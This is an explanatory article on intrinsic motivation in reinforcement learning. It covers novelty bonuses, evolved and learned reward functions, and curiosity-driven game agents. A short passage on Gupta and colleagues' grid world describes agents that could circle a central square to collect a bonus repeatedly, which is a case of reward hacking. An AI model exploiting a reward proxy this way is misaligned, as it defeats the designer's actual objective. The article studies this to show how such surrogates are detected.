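# Intrinsic motivation in artificial agents: rewards an agent generates for itself

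## What it means for an agent to reward itself

In artificial intelligence, intrinsic motivation is a family of methods in which an agent, such as a robot, a game-playing program or a language model, learns from a reward that it computes for itself. The reward may depend on how new a situation is, how badly the agent predicted it, or how much the agent can affect it, but not on a score from a task. Designers use such rewards when they do not yet know the task, or when the task's own reward comes too late or too rarely to learn from. The term comes from psychology. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivations* (Ryan and Deci, 2000) defines intrinsic motivation as doing something "for its inherent satisfactions rather than for some separable consequence". A student who does homework out of curiosity fits this definition, whereas one who does it to please a parent has an extrinsic motive.

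### Learning from reward

Most of this work builds on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the state of its environment (for example, the position on a backgammon board), takes an action, and receives the next state and a number called the reward. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it has observed.

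The agent's aim is a large total of reward over the future, which can mean giving up reward now. Usually later rewards count for less. Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2022), in *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning*, write this discounted return as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that lies ten steps ahead is worth about 0.35 today, and one that lies a hundred steps ahead is worth about 0.00003.

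A value function gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows its policy from there on. A closely related function, Q(s, a), gives the expected return after taking action a in state s. For the best possible policy the two sides of this equation match:

Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Learning algorithms start with poor estimates of these values and keep adjusting them towards this equality, so value spreads backwards from a rewarded state to the states that lead to it. *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (Barto, 2012) gives the example of an early backgammon move that sets up a win much later. Once a program has learned good value estimates, the rise in expected return immediately reinforces that move.

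Reinforcement learning differs from the more familiar kind of machine learning, which minimises a loss on a fixed dataset. In that kind, a designer collects examples with the right answers attached, and the program adjusts its parameters until its own answers come close. A reinforcement learning agent receives a score for the action it took but isn't told the right action. Its behaviour also determines what data it gets, so a robot that never opens a door collects no data about the room behind it. Barto compares driving an error to zero to looking for a particular web site, which ends when one finds it, and maximising reward to looking for the best-tasting wine, which in principle requires trying every wine.

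### When the reward is too rare to find

A reinforcement learning agent needs some reward to start learning. In many tasks the reward is sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step and appears only after a long run of correct actions.

A row of 20 locked doors shows how hard it can be to learn from rare rewards. At each door, the agent has two choices. One leads to the next door, and the other ends the attempt and returns the agent to the start. The agent gets a reward of 1 for passing the last door and no other reward. If it chooses at random, it passes each door with probability ½ and all 20 with probability (½)²⁰, so it succeeds once in 1,048,576 attempts on average. Until the first success, every return is zero. If the value estimates also start at zero, they stay there because the algorithm has no reward to propagate back to earlier doors, and the agent learns no more from an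 attempt that ends at the nineteenth door than from one that ends at the first.

An agent that remembers which choices have worked can start each attempt by replaying the doors it knows. It then guesses at each new door until it gets one wrong, which ends the attempt but shows that the other choice is correct. Since each failure teaches it the right choice at one door, it can fail at most 20 times with twenty doors. It therefore reaches the reward by its 21st attempt at the latest, and on its 11th on average, because each guess has an even chance of being right.

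The lock and its reward are the same in both cases, but the second agent has a reason to go to the edge of what it knows and try something there before it has found any reward. The lock makes this easy because the doors never change, the agent's memory is perfect, and every untried choice can be listed. Intrinsic rewards are attempts to get a similar effect in environments where no such list is possible.

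### A bonus for novelty

The simplest of these rewards comes from counting. Each time the agent enters a state, it adds one to its count n for that state and receives

r_intrinsic = 1/√n

The first visit to a state earns 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. Barto lists the "exploration bonus" that Richard Sutton proposed in 1991 as an early form of intrinsic reward. If each door in the lock counts as a state, the agent now earns something whenever it gets past a door. Within a step, a correct choice at the first door brings a higher return than a wrong one, and the doors the agent has reached least often carry the largest bonus. Learning can therefore begin before the one-in-a-million success, though the agent may need more than 21 attempts to succeed, because an ordinary learning algorithm changes its estimates gradually and still makes some random moves.

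When there is also a task, the usual practice is to add the two rewards:

r = r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic

Here β sets how much novelty counts relative to the task. Aubret and colleagues describe a weighted sum of this kind as the main approach; they put a weight on each term, and a designer can set either weight to zero. Suppose a known food patch yields an extrinsic reward of 0.2 at every visit, while a newly found room offers only novelty. With β = 0.5, the agent earns more from the room than from the food for the first six visits, and less from the seventh on. With β = 0.1, it never earns more from the room, so an agent that compares only immediate rewards will not go in.

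Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, point out that adding an intrinsic reward changes the problem the agent is solving, so it may pursue novelty at the expense of the task. They suggest using intrinsic rewards that fade, so that the agent eventually returns to the original problem. Another option is to split learning into a developmental phase with only intrinsic reward and a mature phase with only extrinsic reward, although they consider a strict separation neither realistic nor necessary.

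The counting bonus fades only if the agent returns to the same states. A robot's camera rarely captures the same image twice. If each image is treated as a separate state, every count stays at 1 and every image gets the full bonus, so the agent can no longer use the bonus to decide where to go. In environments like this, the reward has to depend on something the agent has learned about its surroundings rather than on a raw count.

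*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (Chentanez, Barto and Singh, 2004) describes an early agent that generated some of its own rewards. It lived in a simulated playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, two blocks that turned music on and off, and a toy monkey that made frightened sounds only if the room was dark, the music was playing and the bell rang. Getting a sound out of the monkey took a sequence of 14 actions. The agent received an intrinsic reward whenever the light or sound changed and it had failed to predict the change, in proportion to the size of its error. The learning rule added this to any extrinsic reward in a single update. After a few unexpected changes of the light, the agent repeatedly tried to cause the change itself. With practice it got better at both causing and predicting the event, so the reward shrank and the agent moved on, which the researchers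 describe as getting "bored". The agent learned how to produce changes in light and sound, but the researchers had decided in advance that these were the events that mattered.

### Where the idea came from

Psychologists had arrived at the idea of intrinsic motivation decades earlier, because their theories could not explain some behaviour. According to Ryan and Deci, two theories dominated empirical psychology from the 1940s to the 1960s. B. F. Skinner explained behaviour by its external consequences, such as food or money. Clark Hull traced it to the physiological drives of hunger, thirst, sex and the avoidance of pain. In Hull's theory, a bodily deficit makes an animal act, and whatever reduces the drive acts as a reward. A neutral stimulus that often accompanies food or water can become rewarding itself, which psychologists call secondary reinforcement.

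*Beyond Reinforcement* (Ryan, Ryan and Di Domenico, 2019) describes how play and exploration fitted neither account. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles without any reward. *Harry Frederick Harlow*, a memoir of his career by Sidowski and Lindsley, notes that his monkeys learned difficult tasks without first being made hungry or thirsty. Harlow's paper seems to have been the first to use the term "intrinsically motivated". Other experimenters found that hungry rats would sometimes explore unfamiliar spaces rather than eat, that rats would cross electrified grids to reach new places, and that monkeys would press a bar to look out of a window.

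Most psychologists did not accept the Hullian explanation that animals may explore because exploring has led to food before, which would make exploration a case of secondary reinforcement. Barto gives two reasons. Children begin to explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to learn that exploring leads to food. And a secondary reinforcer loses its power unless food or some other primary reward keeps following it, but the chance to explore stays reinforcing without such a reward.

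Another response was to add more drives to the list, and Harlow proposed a "manipulation drive". Robert White argued in 1959 that this would make the concept of a drive unrecognizable. Exploration doesn't arise from a bodily deficit, and no act ends it the way a meal ends hunger. Animals also seek out novelty, which increases the supposed drive, whereas in Hull's theory a decrease should be rewarding. White proposed a general motive to deal effectively with one's environment, and called the result competence.

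Daniel Berlyne proposed that novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity arouse curiosity. He thought that moderate amounts attract most, because the wholly familiar is boring and the wholly strange is unpleasant. A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise, which Barto describes, supports the idea that taste for complexity grows with experience. They put rats in a figure-eight runway with horizontal stripes on the walls of one loop and vertical stripes on the other. To a running rat, the horizontal stripes look nearly constant, while the vertical ones keep changing. Rats that at first preferred the plainer loop later spent most of their time in the busier one, and rats that preferred the busier loop from the start rarely switched. Unlike curiosity as Berlyne described it, which peaks at moderate novelty, the counting bonus is highest for whatever the agent has never seen, however confusing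 that may be.

The two parts of human motivation also combine differently from those in the formula. In 1971 Edward Deci paid one group of participants a dollar for each spatial puzzle they solved and paid another group nothing. After the payments stopped, he left everyone alone with the puzzles and some magazines. The participants he had paid spent much less time on the puzzles than they had before payment began, while the others showed a smaller drop. The study had only 24 participants, and Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that the effect was marginally significant. Ryan and Deci cite a later meta-analysis that Deci co-wrote in support, but they concede that the matter has been hotly debated. If the effect is real, extrinsic reward can reduce intrinsic motivation in people. In r_extrinsic + β · r_intrinsic, the novelty term stays the same however large the extrinsic reward is. The artificial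 version uses the psychologists' term and some of their guesses about what is interesting, but leaves out much of what they mean by motivation.

### Inside and outside the agent

In the standard picture of reinforcement learning, an agent's reward comes from the environment, where a component called the critic scores what the agent does. Every reward therefore looks extrinsic, which makes the phrase "an agent that rewards itself" puzzling.

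Barto and his colleagues divided the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal or robot. The internal environment is everything inside the body except the part that learns from reward, so it includes the state of the body, the memories and the critic. The theory's "agent" is only the part that learns from reward, and the critic, as Barto and Şimşek put it, is in the animal's head. A pat on the head is an external event, but it becomes a reward signal only after the nervous system processes it.

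All of an animal's reward signals, including those for food, therefore arise inside it, so "intrinsic" cannot simply mean "from inside". *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a later article by Singh, Lewis and colleagues with the same main title as the playroom paper, adds that intrinsic and extrinsic motivation both depend on the animal's internal and external environments. Harlow's monkeys needed puzzles from the external environment, and how appealing food is depends on how full the animal is. Barto cites an experiment in which hungry rats learned to run down an alley for food. When they were tested after they were no longer hungry, they immediately ran more slowly, before they could have learned that the food was now worth less to them.

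Barto and Şimşek distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic reward by purpose: an extrinsic reward function serves one particular problem, such as winning at backgammon or dispatching elevators, while an intrinsic one helps with a wide class of problems. Aubret and colleagues, following Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frederic Kaplan, distinguish them by how the signal arises. An intrinsic reward depends on comparing pieces of information, whatever they are about, while an extrinsic reward is a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's earlier experience. By this criterion, hunger is extrinsic even though it is internal. Similarly, a robot's reward for a full battery is extrinsic because the same charge always produces the same signal, but its novelty bonus for a given corridor is intrinsic because it falls each time the robot passes through. Neither criterion makes the boundary perfectly sharp,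 and Singh and colleagues came to see the two kinds of reward as lying on a continuum.

For someone building an agent, the learning procedure stays the same wherever the boundary runs. Jürgen Schmidhuber made this point about artificial curiosity in 1991: the mechanism that already handles ordinary goals can handle curiosity too. What remains is to choose the function that produces the reward, and beyond simple counting researchers have tried five main kinds:

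- Prediction: the agent earns reward when an observation departs from the forecast of its world model, the part of it that predicts what will follow an action.
- Learning progress: the agent earns reward while its predictions or abilities are improving, and nothing for what it has mastered or cannot learn.
- Control: the agent earns reward for reaching situations in which its actions have the most influence on what it will observe next.
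- Skills: the agent earns reward for behaving in clearly different ways on different instructions, which gives it a repertoire before any task arrives.
- Self-agreement: a language model earns reward when it is confident in its own answer, or when its repeated answers to the same question match.

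## Simulated foragers that do better when rewarded for more than food

For each of the five kinds of reward above, researchers decided in advance what an agent should find worth doing. A computer search can decide this instead. It gives copies of an agent different reward functions, lets each copy learn over its lifetime, and keeps the reward function whose copies do best. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed this in 2009 in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with evolution as their model. Natural selection favours animals that leave many offspring, but an animal's reward signals come from eating and mating, and apparently also from play and exploration. In 2010 Singh and colleagues ran the search on simulated animals that had to find food. The reward functions that led the animals to eat the most rewarded other things as well as eating.

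### The optimal reward problem

The method needs a learning agent, a distribution of environments, a set of reward functions that the agent could use, and a fitness function F, which gives a score to a whole lifetime. Fitness is the designer's objective: it settles how good a life was, but the agent need not receive it as reward. The optimal reward function is

r* = the r that maximises the expected value of F(h)

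where h is the history of a lifetime in which the agent learns from r, in an environment drawn at random. To estimate this value for one candidate, a program draws an environment, starts an agent with no experience, lets it learn from r until its life ends, and records its fitness. It repeats this many times and takes the average.

Within its lifetime, each agent searches for a policy that earns a lot of r in its environment. An outer search, across lifetimes, looks for the r whose learners reach the highest fitness. Because agents inherit only their reward function, Singh and colleagues expected the outer search to pick up what environments have in common and each agent to learn what is particular to its own. For example, if food always comes in boxes but their locations vary between environments, the reward function can encode that boxes matter, while each agent has to learn where its own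 boxes are.

The set of candidates must include the simplest reward function, which gives the agent reward equal to each gain in fitness. The best candidate therefore does at least as well as this one. It is less obvious that any candidate could do better, since an agent rewarded for other things would have to eat more than an agent rewarded only for eating.

### Two boxes and a late supply of food

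The animal in the first experiment lived on a 6 × 6 grid, divided into four rooms by barriers with gaps in them. Two of the grid's four corners held a box, so there were six possible environments. The animal could move north, south, east or west, open a box, or eat. A closed box contained food. After the animal opened it, the box was half-open for one step, and the animal had to eat in that step or the food escaped. An open box closed again with probability 0.1 at each step. Each meal added one to the animal's fitness and left it satiated for one step, and at all other times it was hungry.

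The animal learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that adjusts its estimate of each action's value to better fit the equation given earlier. The reward could depend on the animal's hunger and the state of the boxes, but not on its location. The researchers tried 54,000 such reward functions and averaged the results over 200 sampled environments. They scored each reward function using the learning rate and the rate of random actions that worked best for it, so the food-only rewards did not do worse because of poor tuning.

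In the "constant" condition, the animal lived for 10,000 steps and food was available throughout. In the "step" condition, it lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000, so nothing it did in that half could raise its fitness. The table shows the winning reward function in each condition. The last column shows the best food-only reward function in the step condition, where the reward depends only on whether the animal has just eaten or is hungry.

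| Situation | Winner, constant | Winner, step | Best food-only, step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box open | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.01 |
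| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.01 |

In the constant condition, the best reward function gives a hungry animal 0.1 or 0.2 when a box is half-open. In the step condition, the reward for opening a box is slightly negative, but higher than the −0.05 a hungry animal otherwise gets at each step. With the researchers' discount factor of 0.99, a hungry animal that never opens a box has a return of −0.05/(1 − 0.99) = −5. One that opens a box at every tenth step averages −0.046 per step, for a return of about −4.6, so learning favours opening boxes. Value also spreads backwards from the half-open box to the squares that lead there, so the animal learns the route before there is anything to eat. When food appears, the animal is already going to the boxes and opening them, and only has to learn to eat.

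Under the food-only reward, the animal receives −0.01 for every step it is hungry. During the first 10,000 steps its return is −1 whatever it does, so its experience gives it no lasting reason to prefer a box to bare floor.

Negative rewards for hunger also lead the animal to explore. All action values start close to zero, so any action the animal tries soon looks worse than the ones it hasn't tried, and it tries those next. Food-only rewards that set hunger at exactly zero did much worse than the best reward, presumably because they lack this effect.

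The winning functions also give more reward for eating when both boxes are open. In the step condition, animals with the winning reward ran back and forth between the boxes and ate from both. In most environments this is better than waiting at one box, because a box takes ten steps on average to close and the walk to the other one is usually shorter. Animals with the food-only reward mostly loitered near one box until it closed. Some other reward functions kept both boxes open even more of the time, but animals with those rewards ate less because they didn't stop to eat. The reward for play therefore has to be large enough that the animals learn the route between the boxes, but small enough that they still stop to eat.

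### Worms that never come back to the same place

The second experiment used a simulated bird on a 3 × 3 grid, with walls that made each row a dead-end corridor. A worm lay at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could observe its position, whether it was hungry, and whether its square held a worm, but not whether other squares did. Its fitness was the number of worms it ate in 10,000 steps.

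This agent learned a world model by counting. For each action in each situation, it recorded how often each result had followed, and at every step it computed the plan that would be best if those frequencies were correct. Its reward had two parts:

r = β_F · (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. The second part is therefore a bonus for actions the bird has neglected. The bonus is 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten, and close to 1 after a hundred. The search produced a weight of 0.147 for eating and 0.989 for the neglected actions.

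Birds with this reward ate 408.7 worms on average. Birds that moved at random ate 60.5, and birds rewarded only for eating ate 1.1.

The food-only bird does worse than chance because its model treats what the bird can observe at the moment as the whole situation. Suppose the bird wanders into the top corridor and eats a worm there. The next worm is in one of the other corridors, and none will return to the top one until the bird has eaten elsewhere. The model can't represent this, because it contains only how often the bird has found a worm by moving to the end of the top corridor. After nine more visits without a worm, the estimated chance is one in ten. The estimate keeps falling but never reaches zero, while the estimate for a corridor where the bird has never found a worm is zero. The best plan under this model is therefore always to try the top corridor again. Singh and colleagues describe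 the model as "hallucinating" food in places where the bird has eaten before, and report that the bird got stuck in most of the sampled environments.

The bonus doesn't correct the bird's faulty model, so the bird still overrates the place where it last ate. But each visit makes returning less rewarding for a while, which makes the other corridors more attractive, and the bird ends up searching them systematically. Unlike a counting bonus, which would fade as the bird grew older, this bonus recovers, so it suits a world where the food keeps moving and the bird has to explore for its whole life.

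### Eating and play on one continuum

The search compared reward functions by fitness alone, with no separate category for play, and the best ones rewarded meals, half-open boxes and neglected actions. Singh and colleagues conclude that extrinsic and intrinsic motivation differ only in degree. People call a reward extrinsic when it goes with events closely tied to evolutionary success, and intrinsic when the connection is more distant. Sex is more closely tied to reproductive success than childhood play is, but both only predict it. Barto, Singh and Lewis, in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines*, likewise find "no hard and fast features" that separate the two kinds of signal.

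The experiments support this as an account of why a reward exists, but rewards can still be classified by how the signal arises. Under the criterion that Aubret and colleagues adopt, the bird's bonus for neglected actions is intrinsic, because it depends on what the bird has done before, and its reward for eating is extrinsic. The reward for a half-open box is also extrinsic, because the same state always brings the same amount, even though this is the reward that makes the animal play. The two methods classify this reward differently, and the experiments don't show which method is better.

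### A remedy for limited agents

Both foragers have limitations that make it hard for them to do well with a food-only reward. The Q-learner in the boxes world would find the best policy from that reward if it had unlimited time in an unchanging environment, but it has only 10,000 or 20,000 steps, and in the step condition the environment changes halfway through. A longer life would not help the bird, because its model is wrong. Potential-based reward shaping would not help it either, because such shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, and the policy that looks best under the bird's model is the one that gets it stuck.

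Singh and colleagues quote a similar argument about human preferences by Samuelson and Swinkels. A person who fully understood the causal structure of the world would do best, in evolutionary terms, by caring only about the number of their descendants. Without that understanding, people do better if they value intermediate things such as food and sex.

If this explanation is right, a surrogate reward should lose its advantage when the agent's limitation is removed. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this with a bird that could see the worm but could plan only a fixed number of steps ahead. Reaching a worm took at most eight steps of planning. With a planning depth of zero, the bird acted at random under any reward. With a depth of eight or more, it behaved optimally under the food-only reward, so no other reward could do better. At depths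 in between, a bird with the food-only reward wandered when the worm was too far away for its plans to reach. The bonus for neglected actions made it search instead, and at some depths this improved its performance at least as much as two extra steps of planning.

The researchers also reran the bird that cannot see the worm, this time for 200,000 steps. At the rate they report, a bird rewarded only for food would eat fewer than two worms in that time. The bird with the best reward ate one about every 13 steps. A third bird, which remembered the corridors it had checked since its last meal and planned accordingly, ate one about every 9 steps. The best reward made up for most of the harm done by the poor model, but a designer who can build a better model should prefer to do so.

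In another experiment, the best reward discouraged the agent from going where its predictions failed. The grid had a dark room in the middle, made of two squares that the agent could not tell apart. Under the food-only reward, the agent kept entering and leaving on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. When the reward could also depend on the model's recent errors, the search gave those errors a negative weight, −0.963, and the agent took the longer route around the room. It ate 0.090 worms per step instead of 0.014, almost as many as the best agent that avoids the room. A small bonus for rarely tried actions encouraged it to build a model, since its predictions were bad everywhere at the start.

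The playroom agent described earlier earned reward when its predictions failed, while the dark-room agent lost reward. The playroom agent could learn to predict its light and bell, but the dark-room agent learned nothing by staying there because it could not represent the difference between the two squares, however often it went in.

The same reward also worked in a different environment, where a fan blew the agent away from the food. The agent ate 0.078 worms per step there, compared with 0.081 under a reward optimised for that environment and 0.034 under the food-only reward. Sorg and colleagues also used a standard test in which a program swings a two-part arm until its tip rises above a line. A reward for the height of the tip helped the program at every setting except the coarsest, where it could barely represent the height.

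These results make a convincing case, with some reservations, that surrogate rewards help because agents are limited. The fair comparison is between the best limited agent with the designer's own reward and the best limited agent with any reward. Finding either is intractable, so the researchers used one conventional agent as their baseline, and a better-tuned baseline would narrow the gap. They also chose the ingredients of the reward with each agent's weakness in mind. They conjecture that an unlimited agent never benefits from a surrogate reward, which fits the planning experiment, but they do not prove it.

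### Learning the reward by gradient

Testing 54,000 reward functions over whole lifetimes of 10,000 steps in each of 200 environments takes 108 billion steps, before any tuning, and each of those functions consisted of only seven numbers. Such a search is infeasible for a reward function with thousands of parameters.

Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, instead adjusted the reward a little at a time, in the direction that improves the designer's objective, using the experience that the agent gains during its life. This worked for agents that plan. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to agents that learn a policy directly. Their agent has a policy with parameters θ and a neural network with parameters η that produces the intrinsic reward. After each batch of experience, the method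 makes two updates:

1. It changes θ to increase the sum of extrinsic and weighted intrinsic return, which gives a new policy θ′.
2. It changes η to increase the extrinsic return of θ′ alone.

The second update needs to know how the reward affects the score, although the reward acts on the score only through learning. The chain rule supplies this:

∂(extrinsic return)/∂η = ∂(extrinsic return)/∂θ′ · ∂θ′/∂η

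The last factor measures how a slightly different reward would have changed the policy update, and the factor before it measures how that change in the policy would have affected the score.

Zheng and colleagues added this learned reward to a standard learning program and tested it on 15 Atari games. It improved performance on all 15, and by more than ten percent on nine. The comparison somewhat favours the new method because they tried a range of settings for it and plotted the best results, but kept the standard program at its default settings.

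A further test used simulated walking and running bodies, without such tuning for each task. The program received its extrinsic reward only once every 20 steps. The learned reward improved performance on four of the five bodies but worsened it on the fifth, called Ant. The researchers also trained the policy on the learned reward alone, so that only the reward network learned from the extrinsic reward. Performance was similar on three bodies, worse on one and better on one. A policy can therefore learn a task from a substitute reward, provided that another part of the system trains on the extrinsic reward.

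Sparse reward remains a problem even with gradients. In the lock with 20 doors, the second update would have no success to learn from until the agent first got through. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) combines a reward that the agent learns for itself with exploration bonuses, so that the agent is rewarded for exploring before its first success.

### Curiosity that nobody programmed

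The 2018 method learns a reward for one agent on one task. *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (Zheng, Oh and colleagues, 2019) returned to learning a reward over many lifetimes. Each agent starts with a random policy and learns only from the intrinsic reward, while the reward network carries over from one life to the next and learns to maximise the extrinsic reward over a whole life. The network also has a memory of everything that has happened in the current life, including the extrinsic rewards, so it can reward the same event differently early and late in that life.

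In one environment, an invisible goal stayed in the same place for a lifetime of 200 attempts and moved for the next lifetime. The learned reward encouraged the agent to visit new places until it found the goal, and from then on to return there. Agents learned faster with it than with a counting bonus, which kept rewarding exploration after they had found the goal. The network was not programmed to value novelty, but learned from its training lifetimes to reward exploration while it was useful.

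Another environment contained three objects whose values varied from life to life. Object A was worth between −1 and 1, B between −0.5 and 0, and C between 0 and 0.5. The learned reward led agents to try A and C, stay with whichever was better, and avoid B. When Zheng and colleagues made A and C swap values every 250 attempts, the learned reward for the object the agent currently preferred turned negative shortly before the swap. The agent's choices then became more random, and it adapted faster after the swap. Agents performed much worse when the reward network saw only the current step, because most of this behaviour depends on earlier events.

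The researchers compared their method, which passes on a reward, with RL², which passes on a policy with a memory, trained over many lifetimes. RL² did better as long as the agent stayed the same. But when they swapped the agent's left and right actions and its up and down actions, the transferred policy performed poorly, while new agents could still learn from the reward. The reward also worked for agents that could move diagonally and for agents that used a different learning algorithm. It is based on changes in the agent's situation rather than on particular actions, so an agent with different actions can still use it. However, learning starts more slowly than with a transferred policy, because every new agent begins with a random one.

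### The score outside the agent

All these methods require a designer to define success beforehand, as fitness or an extrinsic reward, and to measure it often enough to compare reward functions. For the lifetime methods, that means simulating a great many lives. If the designer does not know what the task is, the optimal reward framework does not solve that problem.

The framework does change the point at which the score is needed. In the step condition of the boxes experiment, a new animal learns something useful during 10,000 steps without any fitness, because earlier searches have built the relevant knowledge into its reward. This reply is weaker for the rewards of 2019, because their network takes the extrinsic reward as input throughout the agent's life. In both cases, the knowledge concerns a particular family of environments. In a world where nothing changes, for example, a reward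 that turns negative shortly before every 250th attempt would only disturb the agent.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tried to reduce the computation needed for the outer search. In *Automatic Reward Design via Learning Motivation-Consistent Intrinsic Rewards*, they build the intrinsic reward from events that a designer lists, such as eating an apple or winning a fight, and learn only how much each event should count. They choose the weights so that the intrinsic reward changes the policy in nearly the same direction as the extrinsic reward would. This narrows the search but relies again on some of the designer's guesses about what matters.

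Keeping the designer's objective in the outer loop can also expose a bad surrogate. In *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023) deliberately gave agents misleading extra rewards. In a cart-and-pole balancing task, the extra reward favoured the actions of a policy that balances badly. Agents that simply added it to the task's reward scored about 9, compared with about 476 for agents whose outer loop learned how much weight to give it. When the extra reward was helpful, simple addition scored slightly higher, at 499 against 487. In a grid world, the researchers offered a bonus of 50 for entering the central square and 100 for reaching the goal. An agent could collect the bonus repeatedly by circling around the centre. The outer loop learned to penalise entering that square, which it could do because it evaluated the agent by the reward for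 reaching the goal.

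## Game-playing agents trained on curiosity alone

Unlike the learned rewards in the previous section, a reward for prediction error works without an outer loop that checks it against the designer's objective. Researchers can therefore put an agent in a video game, hide the score and watch what it learns. For *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Edwards and colleagues did this in 54 simulated environments. Their agents learned to score points in most of the games, but in a few they did worse than an agent that pressed buttons at random.

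### Prediction error as a reward

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding agents for prediction error in 1991. In the version that Burda and colleagues used, each step goes as follows:

1. The agent sees an image x and takes an action a.
2. Its world model f predicts the features of the next image. Features are a list of numbers, φ(x), that the agent computes from an image, usually with a neural network.
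3. The agent computes the features of the image x′ that actually follows. Its reward is the squared distance between the two lists.
4. The world model adjusts its parameters to make this error smaller next time.

The reward is therefore

r = ‖f(x, a) − φ(x′)‖²

Suppose the model predicts the features (0.2, 0.5) and the next image has the features (0.5, 0.1). The reward is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. If the model later predicts (0.4, 0.2) for the same event, the reward drops to 0.02. The policy learns to go where the errors are large, and the world model learns from what the agent finds there. The errors then shrink, and the agent has to look elsewhere for reward.

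This squared error is a form of surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to what happened. If we treat the model's forecast as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, surprisal increases linearly with the squared error.

The reward depends a good deal on which features the agent predicts. The simplest choice is the image itself, which in these experiments was a grey picture of 84 × 84 pixels, or 7,056 numbers. With brightness between 0 and 1, an error of 0.1 at every pixel gives a total squared error of about 71, while a key that covers 25 pixels and unexpectedly vanishes adds at most 25. The agent would therefore get more reward from a slightly wrong prediction of the background than from the key vanishing.

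Burda and colleagues wanted features that are compact, so that they are easy to predict; sufficient, so that they include everything important; and stable, so that the reward doesn't change merely because the features do. None of their four candidates clearly had all three properties.

| Features | How the agent obtains them | Compact | Sufficient | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Uses the image itself | No | Yes | Yes |
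| Random | Passes the image through a network with random parameters that never change | Maybe | Maybe | Yes |
| Autoencoder | Trains a network to compress images so that a second network can reconstruct them | Yes | Yes | No |
| Inverse dynamics | Trains a network so that the features of two successive images reveal the action between them | Yes | Maybe | No |

Deepak Pathak and colleagues introduced the inverse-dynamics features in 2017 and tested them on Super Mario Bros. and the shooting game VizDoom. The network learns these features by inferring the agent's action, so it can ignore things that don't help with that, such as a cloud that drifts by regardless of what the agent does. But Aubret and colleagues point out that the features can also miss important effects that the agent sees only several steps after its action, such as a door in another room that opens when the agent pulls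 a lever.

### Fifty-four environments without a score

The environments were 48 Atari games, Super Mario Bros., a two-player version of Pong, two simulated robotics tasks and two three-dimensional mazes. In the main experiments, the agents learned only from images and their own prediction error. Burda and colleagues recorded the game score to measure how well the agents played, but never used it in training.

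They also withheld the signal that a game has ended, because it can reveal information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will reach a high score without any curiosity. Without the signal, death was just another change of screen, and the agent's expected return continued into the next game.

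The agents' scores rose during training in most games, and in some they were comparable to those of agents trained on the game's own reward. The curious agents outscored a random player in 75% of the Atari games with inverse-dynamics features and in 70% with random features. (The paper's appendix gives 71% and 67% for most of the training period.) A random player is easy to beat because it loses quickly in most games. Pixels worked badly as features everywhere. Random features did surprisingly well, and the learned inverse-dynamics features beat them in only 55% of the games. Burda and colleagues suggest that Atari images are simple enough for a random network to preserve most of the important information, and that the world model learns more easily when the features don't change.

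In Super Mario Bros., an agent trained on 2,048 copies of the game at once discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. An agent trained on 128 copies explored much less. A simulated robot learned to hit two balls with a paddle, and another with eight controllable joints learned to move in a way that resembled walking.

The researchers hoped that an agent could learn in environments where nobody had written a reward, then use what it learned elsewhere. To test this, they trained agents on the first level of Super Mario Bros. and moved them to other levels, still with curiosity as their only reward. On the second level, agents with either kind of features explored further than agents that started from scratch. On the third level, which has a night-time colour scheme, only the agents with inverse-dynamics features benefited from their earlier training. This is limited evidence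 for transfer, because it comes from two pairs of levels in one game and the task stayed the same.

### Why curiosity raised the score

In Breakout, an agent can score points without being rewarded for them. Each brick the ball removes earns points and leaves the wall more irregular and harder to predict. When the player runs out of lives, the game restores the full wall, which the agent has seen many times. To keep seeing unfamiliar patterns, the agent has to keep the ball in play. In other games, too, dying returns the player to the opening screens, where the world model makes few errors. The agents therefore learned to avoid dying, even though it carried no penalty.

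Burda and colleagues attribute the high scores to the way games are designed. Designers lay out levels to keep players interested, so progress usually leads to new sights. If so, we learn more about games than about curiosity from the scores. In a game that sent every player who died to a random level they had never seen, an agent with the same reward might learn to die as quickly as possible.

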